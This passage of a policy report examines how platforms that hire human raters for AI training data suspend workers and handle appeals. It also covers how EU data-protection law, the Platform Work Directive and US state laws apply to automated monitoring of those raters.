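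It can also explain a failed test afterwards and then stop using the question. If an expert who earns $150 an hour needs six minutes to prepare a replacement, replacing five questions costs about $75. The old questions can become training examples. Doing this for every wrong answer would be too expensive on a cheap labelling job, but the cost is modest when someone's main income depends on the result.

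### Suspensions and appeals

In the same survey, 31% of respondents said a platform or employer had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. A former Outlier worker described three months without work after receiving a notice about breaking community guidelines. Support replied with what looked like a template, and there was no formal way to appeal. A manager who knew the worker eventually got the account restored, which led the worker to suspect that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension.

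Another former Outlier worker, a business expert, described being marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers often avoided the work of an appeal by advising people to raise their average by completing more good tasks. That may be sensible for one unlucky grade, but the wrong grade stays in the records. If the company uses the grades to choose or train other raters, it will repeat the reviewer's mistake.

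These accounts come only from workers, and a platform might have had evidence it did not share. But mistaken suspensions are common in other platform work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

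Human review need not be very expensive. In the earlier example of an activity classifier, the platform flagged 135 of its 1,000 raters, and 95 of those flagged were careful. If an expert paid $150 an hour spent half an hour on each flagged rater's work, the review would cost about $10,000, or roughly $107 for each careful rater it saved from a mistaken suspension. This assumes the expert is always right. A hurried reviewer who sees only the flag and the activity trace would probably repeat the classifier's errors, so the reviewer needs to look at the rater's judgments.

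Appeals can also improve the monitoring. If most successful appeals concern the same gold question, the question is probably wrong. If most come from people who read for a long time without touching the mouse, the activity flag is unreliable. The platform learns this only if it records why each appeal succeeded.

### Data protection law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law behind noyb's complaints against Outlier, protects freelancers as well as employees. It also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor people inside it. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) explain that an employer needs a valid legal ground to process workers' data, and that workers have the right to find out what data the employer holds and to access it.

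The GDPR also restricts decisions that an algorithm makes alone and that significantly affect someone's life. In the most important recent case, the Dutch regulator found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings and had not told drivers enough about this, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The fine is the second-largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

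A rating platform that automatically closes an account after a low agreement score or a suspicious activity trace would be doing something similar. The work is different, but raters would also lose income without a person having checked the score or trace.

In January 2024, the French regulator announced a €32 million fine against Amazon's French warehouse business. Amazon's scanners recorded interruptions in work, including idle periods of ten minutes or more, and flagged workers who scanned items less than 1.25 seconds apart. The regulator considered this excessively intrusive and objected to how long Amazon kept the data. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In 2023, a German court had allowed continuous performance tracking at an Amazon warehouse, so it is not settled how the same law applies to activity trackers.

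Enforcement is also patchy. Gaudio and Nogarede compared ten EU countries and found very few cases about algorithmic management outside platform work. In a survey they cite, 69% of managers said their firm's algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data, which is hard to believe of software that assigns or evaluates people's work.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets more specific rules. A platform must tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them, and a human must decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can obtain human review of significant decisions and contest them. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before changing these systems.

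The directive bans processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban could affect a rating platform that tried to infer boredom or anxiety from keystrokes or a webcam. It also requires platforms to give workers a private channel for communicating with each other. Raters could use the channel to organise and compare instructions, but also to compare gold questions, so platforms may need to replace those questions more often.

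These rules about algorithms cover self-employed people as well as employees, and the directive counts work done entirely online as platform work, so they probably cover freelance raters in the EU who work through platforms such as Outlier. A rater who is an ordinary employee of a contractor may be protected only by the GDPR and national employment law. The directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A rater presumed to be an employee could claim rights such as the minimum wage, which would affect unpaid time beyond an AET.

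Most EU countries have not yet put these rules into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Germany and Denmark had not published a draft by the day before the deadline.

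A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country has turned it into national law. Of the countries where noyb filed its complaints, only Italy met the deadline, so raters in Austria, France and the Netherlands still have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

Even a right to information has limits. *Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes drivers who won access to data about pay and dismissals from Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola but could not use it to achieve systematic improvements. One reason is that the systems compare workers with each other, so workers who know the rule still can't tell what result their own work will get. Raters scored by agreement have the same problem, because they may know the exact formula but not whether the other raters will notice an error. *Data Laws at Work* argues that laws should restrict harmful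 practices instead of only requiring companies to explain them.

### Rules in the United States and elsewhere

No general US federal law gives raters comparable rights, and most of the relevant state laws depend on whether someone is an employee. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor phone calls, e-mail or internet use, and Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. These laws can help raters who are employees of a contracting company, but generally not those who are independent contractors. They require employers to disclose that they monitor staff, but not to explain how they use the data. California, New York and several other states require employers to disclose work quotas, but only in warehouses.

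California's privacy law goes further, and *Data Laws at Work* calls it the most developed data-rights law for workers in the US. It covers contractors as well as employees, and lets California residents find out what personal information a large business holds about them. In 2025 the state's privacy agency adopted rules that add duties for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, including those about contractors' work and pay. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A freelance rater in California may therefore soon have more rights when an automated system suspends them than one in New York who does the same tasks for the same platform.

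Many raters live in countries such as Kenya and India, where neither the EU directive nor these state laws protect them. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work in 2026, but the treaty binds only countries that ratify it.
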